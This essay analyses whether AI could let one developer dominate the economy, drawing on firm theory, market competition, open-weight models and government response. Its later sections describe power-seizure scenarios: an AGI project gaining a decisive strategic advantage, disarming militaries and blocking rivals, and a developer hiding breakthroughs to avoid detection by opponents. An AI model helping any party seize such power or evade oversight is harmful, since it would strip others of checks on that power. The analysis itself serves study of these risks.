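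Suppose it costs $10 to arrange a task through the market. A firm can organise its first task for $2, and the cost rises by $1 with every thousand tasks it takes on. The firm will stop growing at 8,000 tasks, where the next one would cost $10 either way. If AI halves the firm's internal costs, the firm will grow to 18,000 tasks.

AI could weaken all three of Coase's limits. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could check every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and a central version could learn from all of them. The company could make fewer mistakes by spending more on compute for its most important decisions. And a copy of an AI would not ask for extra pay to give up the independence of a small business. Patel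 gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes real AI firms.

But AI could also make markets cheaper to use. Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organizing work inside a firm, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the first cost more than the second. The Breakdown's *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* points out that websites and email let companies like Apple, Dell and Nike coordinate suppliers around the world instead of doing the work themselves. In the example above, if AI also halves the cost of using the market, to $5, the firm goes back to 8,000 tasks. If the market cost falls to $3, the firm shrinks to 4,000. An argument that AI will lead to one giant company therefore needs a reason why AI would improve coordination inside a company more than coordination between companies.

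### Copies of one AI

The cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) attributed much of this cost to people wanting different things. Managers seek promotion, departments hide bad news, and owners pay to check on both. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work has different aims from the person it is for. If all of a company's workers were copies of an AGI loyal to the chief executive, they could ask each other for information and trust the answers.

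Dai added that mergers between monopolies would remove another kind of waste. Suppose a mining monopoly digs ore for $100 and sells it to a steel monopoly for $150. The steelmaker produces less steel than it would if it paid $100. A single owner could set the internal price at $100 and produce the larger amount. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy.

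Bostrom had made much the same point in his book *Superintelligence*, as a reader noted under Dai's post. Bostrom added that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would have no unhappy employees for competitors to poach or bribe. If he is right, the property that lets an AI company grow would also help it keep its secrets, which would make premise 3 more likely. However, this would apply only once AI had replaced the human researchers who now know the secrets.

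The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling but doubted that loyalty would remove all coordination problems. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled because the plan was too big and complicated to understand, even for employees who shared its aims. Dai replied that the company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses, with the centre intervening only where coordination was useful. Shah answered that if each division were the only producer in its field, nobody could compare it with a better competitor. Dai thought that separate profit and loss accounts would help. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that people can coordinate poorly even when they agree perfectly on aims.

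Experiments with current AI agents suggest that Hanson was right about this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents with the same information could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average. The average fell to 5.12 when the researchers gave all nine agents the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each agent got a different number. Identical agents probably tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way, and the different numbers gave them a basis for splitting up. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. A company staffed by copies would have to deal with this problem, but for some models the remedy seems to be simple.

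It also matters whom the agents work for. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with a team of agents that each served one user. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. The team's agents all ran on the same model, so sharing a model was not enough to match the single agent's result. This fits Dai's view that common aims are what matter, although the single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request at once.

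But better instructions could close the gap. In a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment, the same researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Agents with separate users can work together well if they share good rules.

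This supports the main reply to Dai, that AIs from different companies could cooperate too. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* itself begins with the idea that different AGIs might coordinate easily by merging their goals. Two independent companies might then work together almost as smoothly as two departments in one company, and neither would gain much by buying the other.

A reader of a more recent post on AI and power answered that copies from the same developer would probably still trust each other more than AIs from different developers. If so, customers would have a reason to choose the most widely used AI, and the leader would gain from a network effect. But copies that a developer rents out work for customers with conflicting aims, and Paliskara and colleagues found the worst coordination in that situation. Dai's advantage should be strongest inside businesses that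 the developer runs itself, so the developer's choice of route under premise 4 matters a good deal.

### When local knowledge matters less

A headquarters with perfectly loyal staff might still not know enough to run everything. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey. Nobody could gather it all in one place in time to use it, so he concluded that the person on the spot should decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case by turning local know-how into data that a company can copy to headquarters, and by letting headquarters process far more of that data.

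Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they all bargain over the proceeds, and their shares depend partly on what they could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if the bargaining fails, so she benefits from her effort either way. If headquarters owns the café, she can't do this, so she has less reason to make the effort. But headquarters can make the cafés more productive by coordinating them.

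The balance depends on lambda (λ), the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and alpha (α), the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get alone. Headquarters always has more reason to invest if it owns the cafés. The part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the café and to 1/6 + α/2 if she does. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive too, and produces more overall, whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For that to happen, coordination has to raise returns by more than 60% if she could get 20% of the uncoordinated return alone, and by more than 150% if she could get half.

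This assumes that headquarters can learn what the manager knows. If it cannot, which is the case Hayek described, a café is useless to headquarters without her, and local ownership always produces more. Once AI can record her knowledge and pass it on, central ownership produces more whenever coordination is valuable enough.

The condition also depends on how much information headquarters can handle. If it can track only K of the N cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and an α of 20%, coordination must multiply returns by about 12 to guarantee that central ownership is better if headquarters can track ten cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can track all 100.

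Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this change in retail. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The combined market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends began long before modern AI, and they have other causes, including private-equity firms that buy small businesses and merge them. They are consistent with the theory but don't show that AI will have the same effect on the whole economy.

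The model also allows for some decentralisation. People on the spot should keep control where their knowledge is hard to record, as with manual skill, reading a face, or rare cases on which there is little data. Even an economy run entirely by AI would need local decisions where signals travel too slowly, which is why rovers on Mars have to act on their own. AI agents would also need some authority to deal with events that no contract covers. The law may require separate ownership or a human decision-maker, or people may prefer a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though perhaps not steadily, because local decisions are especially useful in turbulent times.

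The model's main limitation for the argument about one dominant developer is that it does not identify which company grows. Walmart, for example, could become larger by using rented AI to centralise its shops. The model gives a reason to expect bigger firms, but not to expect that the biggest will be an AI developer or that there will be only one.

A giant company would also need more than better information. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that planning inside a firm has to be checked against some outside measure of success, which markets provide through profit and loss. A firm that owned everything would have no such check and could drift away from what people want. He concludes that one "gigafirm" is not inevitable. But this objection applies mainly to a company with all of world output. One with 60% would still trade with the other 40%, and could judge its own divisions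 by comparing them with independent firms.

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents* supposes that everybody gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to earn the highest possible return. It argues that no company becomes too big to manage, because AI agents can copy themselves, and that the fastest-growing company eventually absorbs the rest. The weak step is assuming that the fastest company stays fastest. If all investors have equally good AI and reinvest at the same rate of return, the early winners keep their share but do not increase it. To keep growing faster than the others, a company needs something they cannot copy.

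### Renting out AI or running businesses with it

*The Last Company*, a 2026 blog essay, predicts that developers with much better models will have to choose between continuing to sell access and keeping the best models private to compete with their former customers. It gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic opening a chain of hospitals where AI handles the medical records and advises the staff.

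Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A company with the money and equipment to use information itself can earn more by keeping it secret. They warn that, at the extreme, this could produce a "capital singularity" in which a very few companies, or only one, hold most of the capital and market power.

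Suppose a developer's AI is a year ahead of its rivals' at discovering drugs, and in that year it could find 20 promising drug candidates. If each is worth $500 million by the time human trials begin, allowing for the chance of failure, together they are worth $10 billion.

If the developer sells access, established drug companies can work on all 20 candidates at once in their existing laboratories. Suppose they pay the developer a fifth of the value, or $2 billion. Most of the gain goes to the drug companies, and the developer's value added is less than $2 billion because it has to pay for compute. A year later a rival offers equally good AI, and the price of access falls towards the cost of running the AI.

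If the developer founds its own drug company, it keeps the whole value of each candidate but can develop fewer, because it has to build laboratories and learn to deal with regulators. Suppose it manages five, worth $2.5 billion before those costs. At first it may be no better off than if it had sold access. But a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so the developer would still own its successful drugs long after its technical lead had gone.

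The money would take years to arrive. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a Novartis research executive suggested AI might cut five years from drug discovery, but companies could not use it to bypass human safety trials. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reported that Novartis's chief executive was fairly optimistic but still expected a drug to take seven or eight years instead of twelve. That would give other developers plenty of time to catch up and find different molecules for the same diseases.

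Whether the company rents out its AI or keeps it private also affects how quickly the technology spreads. Customers who rent the AI learn what it can do and how to reorganise their work around it, and they can take that knowledge to another supplier. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Keeping the model private prevents this. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of Google DeepMind, has kept its latest model private, and Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that outside scientists have to guess how to match it. They do know that matching it is possible. According to *The Last Company*, researchers who leave for better-paid jobs are a bigger danger to secrecy than distillation.

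A developer can also gain knowledge by working with customers. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six drug developers and says this work taught the company how it needs to improve Claude. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reported Anthropic's view that the best way to find bottlenecks is to take part in real drug programmes. A developer could learn a trade from its customers and later enter it.

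In practice the developers combine renting and operating. According to Fortune (2025), Isomorphic designs its own drugs and also works on those of its partners. IntuitionLabs reports that Isomorphic's two 2024 partnerships brought upfront payments of $37.5 million and $45 million, with more than $1 billion to follow if the work meets agreed milestones. These deals are halfway between renting and operating, since the developer shares in the drug's success but the partner runs the trials. OpenAI has stayed closer to renting, and PharmaBoardroom describes it as a supplier of tools to existing drug companies.

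Anthropic has gone further towards developing drugs itself. In September, Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that Novo Nordisk will use Anthropic's Claude Science product. Two days later, Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) that the company had set up a biology lab. Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder. The Chinese journalist 龙 reported in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that Mithril had taken a treatment for a rare childhood muscle disease from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months, with Claude handling much of the administration. Human trials, though, could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

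Anthropic has so far limited its own programmes to neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, so it hardly competes with its customers. If it moved into profitable drugs, companies like Novo Nordisk might prefer a supplier that was not also a rival. Entering other industries would likewise bring Anthropic more of their value but give some customers a reason to leave.

Losing those customers could endanger the developer's technical lead. Kahn reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $65 billion in August 2026, helped by demand for its coding tools. A developer that withdrew its best models from sale would give up such revenue, while a rival that kept selling could spend its revenue on more compute. A developer could safely stop selling only if its lead were already secure, or if its own businesses soon earned as much.

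Running its own businesses makes most sense for a developer where a new company needs little equipment and few permits, as in software or financial trading, or where a short lead yields lasting property, such as drug patents. To reach half of world output this way, the developer would have to succeed across most of the economy, including industries with neither advantage. Farming and construction, for example, need land and machines that other people own. The developer could instead keep renting out its AI at a high price, but only if rivals stayed behind for much longer than a year.

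### Escape velocity

A company growing that large would give others many reasons to act against it. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post from August 2026, argues that a company becomes dominant if it passes a self-sustaining level of power, which the post calls "escape velocity", before the people it threatens can recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Whether a company reaches that level depends on how much power it has, how fast it gains more, how readily others will join forces against it and how strong they are together.

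Suppose a company produces 2% as much as everyone else combined, and its opponents need three years to organise. If the company doubles in size relative to the others each year, it will reach 16% by then, and they can still stop it. If it quadruples each year, it will reach 128%, and even a coalition of all the others will be smaller than the company.

The post cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which expanded faster than their enemies could organise, then slowed down and lost to alliances. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together although they were ideological enemies. By analogy, the post argues, a transition to superintelligence that took ten years would be much less likely to produce one dominant company than one that took four. As the first signs of a coalition against Anthropic, it cites Meta starting a price war, large AI companies uniting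 to support open-weight models, and the American government clashing with Anthropic over who has the final say.

The post cites Anthropic's run-rate revenue to show how fast a company can now gain power. That revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, or about 39% a month. Kahn's figure of $65 billion in August implies that growth then slowed to roughly 11% a month, which is still extraordinary for a company of this size but would give opponents much longer to react.

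The comparison with conquerors may understate or overstate how hard it would be to stop an AI company. An invaded country knows it is under attack, but an AI company's customers buy its services because they benefit from them, and may not see a threat until they depend on the company. On the other hand, Napoleon's enemies had to raise armies and agree on a strategy, whereas a government could act alone against a company within its borders, and rivals with good AI of their own might organise faster than any past alliance.

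The post suggests watching the growth of companies' recurring revenue for signs that one of them is approaching escape velocity. This would work fairly well for a developer that rents out its AI, because its sales would reveal its growth. But *The Last Company* advises a developer to keep a breakthrough secret and enter markets through businesses with no visible connection to it. Watching revenue would work badly for a developer that did this, and its opponents might not start to organise until much of the three years had passed.

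## The case that competitors and suppliers would keep power divided

Someone can accept that AI will do nearly all paid work and still expect several companies to supply it. People who take this view think rivals will stay close enough to the leader to matter. They expect AI to be an expensive industry with room for a few firms, all of which will depend on chips, money and customers they don't control.

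### The comparison with cloud computing

In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that he did not think AI would become a monopoly. He said a social network like Facebook tends towards monopoly because each new user makes it more useful to the others. Cloud computing, the business of renting out data centres, lacks this effect, but entering the market takes enormous capital and a great deal of expertise, so it has only "three, maybe four" large firms. Amodei expects the same number in AI.

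He imagined an investor offering someone $100 billion to break into such an industry. The investor would be betting that the newcomer could learn to do everything the existing firms do, and even if it did, its arrival would push down the profits that had attracted it. So few people try, and the existing firms earn margins that are neither astronomical nor zero.

Amodei expects AI models to differ from each other more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini, for example, are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles. He had made the same point in mid-2025 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, joking that being in a room with nine other people who have similar brains does not make him a commodity. He estimated then that three to six competitors would last. Amodei has a stake in these forecasts, because he benefits if investors believe that margins will last and if regulators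 believe that no monopoly is coming.

Patel was more doubtful about profit margins than about the number of firms. He argued that a developer can charge a premium only while its model is better than the alternatives, so a developer that stopped training new models might have two months of profit left. Amodei replied with a simplified example. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, so it makes a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next model. Amodei expects companies to become profitable once training budgets stop growing so fast.

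### Why there would be few sellers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into a very large fixed cost for training a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each task it performs. The more tasks a developer sells, the less each one must contribute to the cost of training. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

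Suppose that training a competitive model costs $10 billion a year and running it costs $1 a job. A developer that sells 10 billion jobs a year spends $2 on each, while one that sells 5 billion spends $3, even if its technology is just as good. Suppose also that nobody would pay $9 for a job, and that customers want another 2.5 billion jobs a year for every dollar the price falls below that. If identical sellers each decide how much compute to buy, and then charge whatever price keeps it busy, they get these results:

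| Sellers | Price per job | Jobs sold by each | Yearly profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 10.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 2 | $3.67 | 6.7 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 3 | $3.00 | 5.0 billion | $0 |
| 4 | $2.60 | 4.0 billion | −$3.6 billion |

A third firm just breaks even, and a fourth stays out because it would lose money. Economists call this Cournot competition. Amodei cited it when he told Patel that profits would not fall to zero in an industry with three firms. This account of competition fits AI fairly well because developers have to order compute long before they know how much customers will want.

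The number of firms the market can support depends on how fast demand grows relative to the cost of training. If training costs rose to $30 billion a year and demand stayed the same, a single seller would make a $10 billion profit, while two sellers would lose about $12 billion each. If demand also tripled, the market would again have room for three. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They warn that this growth increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. But they also expect the market to grow, and say it is unclear whether it will grow faster than spending on compute.

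Competition can also be much fiercer than in the table. Suppose two sellers have equally good AI and plenty of spare compute. If one charges $3.67, the other can charge $3.60 and take every customer. Both have already paid for training, so any price above $1 is better than losing a sale. They keep undercutting each other until the price is almost $1 and each loses nearly $10 billion a year. This is called Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in November 2024. Leading developers were charging barely enough to cover their running costs.

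Such a price war protects customers only while it lasts. If one seller gives up, the survivor can raise the price to $5 and make $30 billion a year. Korinek and Vipra point out that in many digital platform markets in the early 2000s, firms entered and lost heavily for years before a shake-out left one or a few of them with monopoly profits. They saw early signs of this in AI. In March 2024, for instance, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and gave the company a $650 million licensing deal. Low profits are therefore poor evidence that a market will stay competitive, although competition authorities might object to the last few mergers.

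### What helps the leader and what helps its rivals

The leader has an advantage in hiring because researchers prefer to work where there is the most compute and where other good researchers already are. A newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. Korinek and Vipra note that companies such as Google and Meta also have private data that others cannot get, which matters more as developers run out of good public text.

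A leader with more users can learn more from how people use its model. Korinek and Vipra do not think this was the main source of improvement in 2024, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if extra data quickly becomes less useful. User data may matter more now, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training them directly on users' feedback.

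Rivals have caught up quickly despite these advantages. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The top two models, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were so close that a user comparing their answers would be expected to prefer OpenAI's only 55% of the time.

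Researchers carry ideas between companies, and some ideas are easy to rediscover. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that simple changes to a model's design tend not to stay secret for long. He thought the ability to build very complicated systems was easier to protect, because it is spread across a team and no one person can take it to a competitor. He also expected this know-how to matter more as the field matured, which would make catching up harder than it was in 2024.

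A rival that catches up still has to win customers. A company that has built its software around one model has written instructions, added safeguards and designed procedures to suit that model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that an equally capable model may therefore work less well there until the company has adapted all of these.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models relatively easily. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens (short pieces of text) there. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open-weight models that performed about 90% as well. If those averages are representative, closed models received about 97% of the spending. Customers evidently pay a lot for reliability, convenience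 or the last 10% of performance, so a cheap and nearly equal rival restrains the leaders' prices less than one would expect from the table above.

Korinek and Vipra worry that, in the longer term, AI research could speed itself up and widen the leader's lead. This "intelligence feedback loop" could end in monopoly unless progress gets harder quickly enough to prevent it. By contrast, Amodei told Patel that if AI models can build AI models, that ability might eventually spread through the economy until no business had any lasting protection from competitors. He expected this to happen only long after the arrival of his "country of geniuses".

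The two forecasts differ mainly in who gets to use the AI that builds AI. If anyone can rent it, a newcomer no longer needs a team of scarce researchers, and the leader loses one of its best defences. But only the leader speeds up if it keeps that AI private. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools. Even then, a newcomer would need enough compute to use them.

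### What the leader needs from others

A separate argument holds that even the developer with the best AI could not dominate alone, because it depends on other firms. One critic developed this argument in reply to *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a single American developer uses AI to speed up its own research and pulls ahead of everyone else. In the scenario, the company's executives make nearly all the decisions, and only the American government could stop them. The critic replied that the company would also have to satisfy its investors, suppliers and customers.

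The company in *AI 2027* is never profitable, because it spends more than its revenue on compute. It would have to keep raising money from investors, who would ask what it was doing with the money. A developer can rely less on one partner by building its own data centres, but then it needs other partners. When OpenAI set out to rely less on Microsoft, it needed money from the investment company SoftBank, servers from Oracle and chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The critic also pointed out that Altman needed Microsoft's support to survive OpenAI's boardroom crisis in 2023.

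The argument about investors looks weaker after Anthropic's record share sale, which gave the buyers very little control. Investors competing to buy shares cannot insist on many conditions. They would have more influence over a company short of money.

Such a shortage could arise quickly. Amodei gave Patel another simplified example, in which a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers. If serving customers brings in $150 billion, the company makes $50 billion. But it has to order the compute in advance, so if customers want less than expected, it has plenty of spare compute for research but may lose money. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said he spends more cautiously than some competitors because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He said a company that bought trillions of dollars of compute for 2027 would go bankrupt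 if the AI it was waiting for arrived in 2028.

A developer that tries to buy an unbeatable lead risks bankruptcy. Patel objected that spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion would be worthwhile if a competitor was doing the same. Amodei answered that each extra dollar of training improves a model by less than the one before, so the gain might not justify the risk. But the same risk could reduce the number of competitors. A company with other large sources of income, such as Google, can survive a mistake that would bankrupt a specialist, and could then buy the specialist's compute cheaply.

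Suppliers of chips and data centres have more power over developers than investors do. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. At the time, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, so Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI.

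A chipmaker also has a reason to want many customers, since a single dominant customer could bargain down its prices or design its own chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who runs that research firm, argues that Nvidia's Jensen Huang is financing smaller cloud companies to keep any one customer from dominating. But Nvidia's own power is concentrated. If developers competed away their profits while one company sold them all their chips, much of the money would go to the chip company.

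These arguments apply least to Google, which designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and has a large income from advertising. It also supplies compute to Anthropic. If Google became dominant, it would have fewer outsiders to satisfy than Anthropic or OpenAI would in the same position, although it has public shareholders and still needs outside manufacturers to make its chips.

The last part of the ecosystem argument concerns customers. The revenue forecast behind *AI 2027* had OpenAI reaching $100 billion a year by mid-2027, partly by renting out AI workers for $2,000 to $20,000 a month. The critic thought competitors less than a year behind would force those prices down. Most businesses would also need help fitting AI into their work from consultants and software companies, which would keep part of the gains. Compute that serves customers cannot be used for research, so the need to earn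 money would slow the leader's progress.

Developers have made money more easily than the critic expected. Much of Anthropic's growth came from coding, where customers adopt new tools quickly. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that banks, insurers and drug companies take much longer, because their many thousands of employees are experts in something else. A company that wanted half of world output would have to expand from software into industries like these, where the need for outside help should be greatest.

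The critic concedes that the argument becomes weaker once superintelligence exists. An AI system far better than any consultant could fit itself to a customer's business, and it might earn enough by other means to do without investors. It would still need chips, power stations and machines, which take time to build and which other people would own at the start. The ecosystem argument therefore gives good reason to expect power to stay divided before superintelligence, but people who predict domination mostly expect it afterwards.

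### Why Noah Smith changed his mind

Smith found the competitive view more convincing in December 2025, when he wondered whether AI would turn out like airlines or solar power, which are vital but earn low margins. He was much less sure by April 2026, when he published *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*.

Coding agents, which write whole programs instead of only suggesting code, had begun to earn a great deal of money. Most of it went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and xAI, which had recently been at or near the frontier, seemed unable to keep up.

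Smith also saw a way for the two leaders to strengthen their position. Anthropic had delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. If attackers can use a very capable model, a bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, and the attackers then need a better one. Neither side can safely save money by using last year's model. He expected similar arms races in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising. In these fields the second-best model can be worth very little, although ordinary customers may be content with AI that is good enough.

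This reasoning supports high profits at the frontier more than a single winner. A bank that needs the best defence can still choose between two suppliers if their models are equally good. One company could charge monopoly prices only if it stayed clearly ahead. Smith conceded that fast followers, including Google and several Chinese developers, might catch up and drive down margins if progress slowed.

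Later measurements are consistent with his point about security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI found that the average delay for general ability in 2026 has been four months. So the gap is wider in a field where customers have the most reason to pay for the best model.

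### The evidence of autumn 2026

Google caught up within months of Smith's essay, and progress had not slowed. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Google's model first on the company's main index. Three weeks later, the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's newer model, Neon, third behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Three companies thus held the top three places.

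No company led on everything, either. When Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall, it led in only four of the index's nine tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields where they think the best AI is most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. These results fit Amodei's claim that the models are not interchangeable.

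Developers also competed on price. In tests of coding agents, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Neon a score of 59 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 each. The average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable. Google was therefore offering about the same performance as Fable for less than half the cost in coding, which had brought Anthropic much of its revenue. If Anthropic raised its prices sharply, its coding customers could switch to Neon, though they might have to rewrite much of what they had built around Claude.

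Open-weight models put further pressure on prices, and several people have measured how far they are behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases mostly started between two and six months behind, so the lag shows no clear sign of growing.

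Other measurements give longer delays. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months, and calls its stability remarkable because developers of open models have had far smaller budgets. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private tests. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work.

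Even the longer delays are short compared with the time a company would need to take over most of the economy. But the same delay would leave followers further behind if research speeds up. If only the leaders had the tenfold speed-up imagined earlier, they would make as much progress during Kimi's 93-day delay as they now make in about two and a half years.

Public rankings cannot rule this out because they leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, and Anthropic held back Mythos. A developer whose private model was improving much faster than its public ones could look like an ordinary competitor until it released the better model or used it in its own businesses. The autumn rankings are good evidence that no company had a large lead in publicly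 known models, but they are much weaker evidence of how long that will remain true.

### Open weights and the owners of compute

If open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier, anyone can download something nearly as good, which may seem to rule out domination by any developer. Amodei replied in August 2026 that open weights shift power towards whoever owns the most compute. In the three-firm example above, someone who downloads a free model saves the $10 billion a year that training costs, but still has to pay $1 a job to run it. If chips are plentiful, many firms can do this, and they will compete until the price is close to $1.

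If chips are scarce, the price of AI work stays high and the extra money goes to chip owners. Suppose the available chips can do only 10 billion jobs a year, and customers will pay $5 a job for that many. Chip owners will get $4 of that $5, even if the model is free. A developer that owned most of the chips could give away its best model and still have most of the world's AI workforce.

Amodei's reply is a good objection to the idea that publishing weights is enough to spread power, but open weights would still protect customers from a dominant developer as long as several companies rented out compute. A hospital that had downloaded a model could move it to another data centre if its supplier raised prices or cut it off, which it could not do with a closed model it rented.

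Compute is currently divided among several companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out large amounts of it, and several developers are building their own data centres. Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest companies, so he was describing competition among near equals. If good open-weight models were available, one of these companies would need to own most of the chips as well as have the best AI to dominate, and its rivals are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to secure chips of their own.

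## Whether governments would stop the company, absorb it or come to depend on it

If competitors could not keep up with the leading developer, its government might still stop it. The argument for domination by one company assumes that no government will, even though states have armies, courts and tax collectors. People who doubt that a state would step in usually accept that it has the means, but think officials might notice the danger too late, or might by then depend on the company or have joined forces with it.

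### Why a company may be the least likely kind of ruler

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from January, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became, in effect, the government of the world. The argument starts with control of the AI. Whoever builds an AGI has to decide what principles it will follow and who may change them. The obvious choice is to give the project's own board the final word, and the board would then control the AGI and the systems that came after it. (Forethought assumes here that developers can make an AI do what they intend.)

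If AI research then sped up enough, AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, and the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others checked it quickly. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative. For a time, the project would decide what happened in the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

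The chance that a single AI project ends up ruling depends on who runs it, how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to once its growing power is clear. A government's own project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking until they got a copy of the model. A group of governments would be even harder to check, since it would command more force and might include the whole chip supply chain.

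Forethought prefers a project led by several governments, even though it considers that kind the most likely to end up ruling. It expects such a project to do the least harm if it did rule, because democratic government has at least been tried, while corporate governance was not designed or tested to control political power. A company's AGI would answer either to its chief executive, which would probably mean autocracy, or to its board and shareholders. In the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI made the board's cooperation unnecessary. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would hold power over everyone else.

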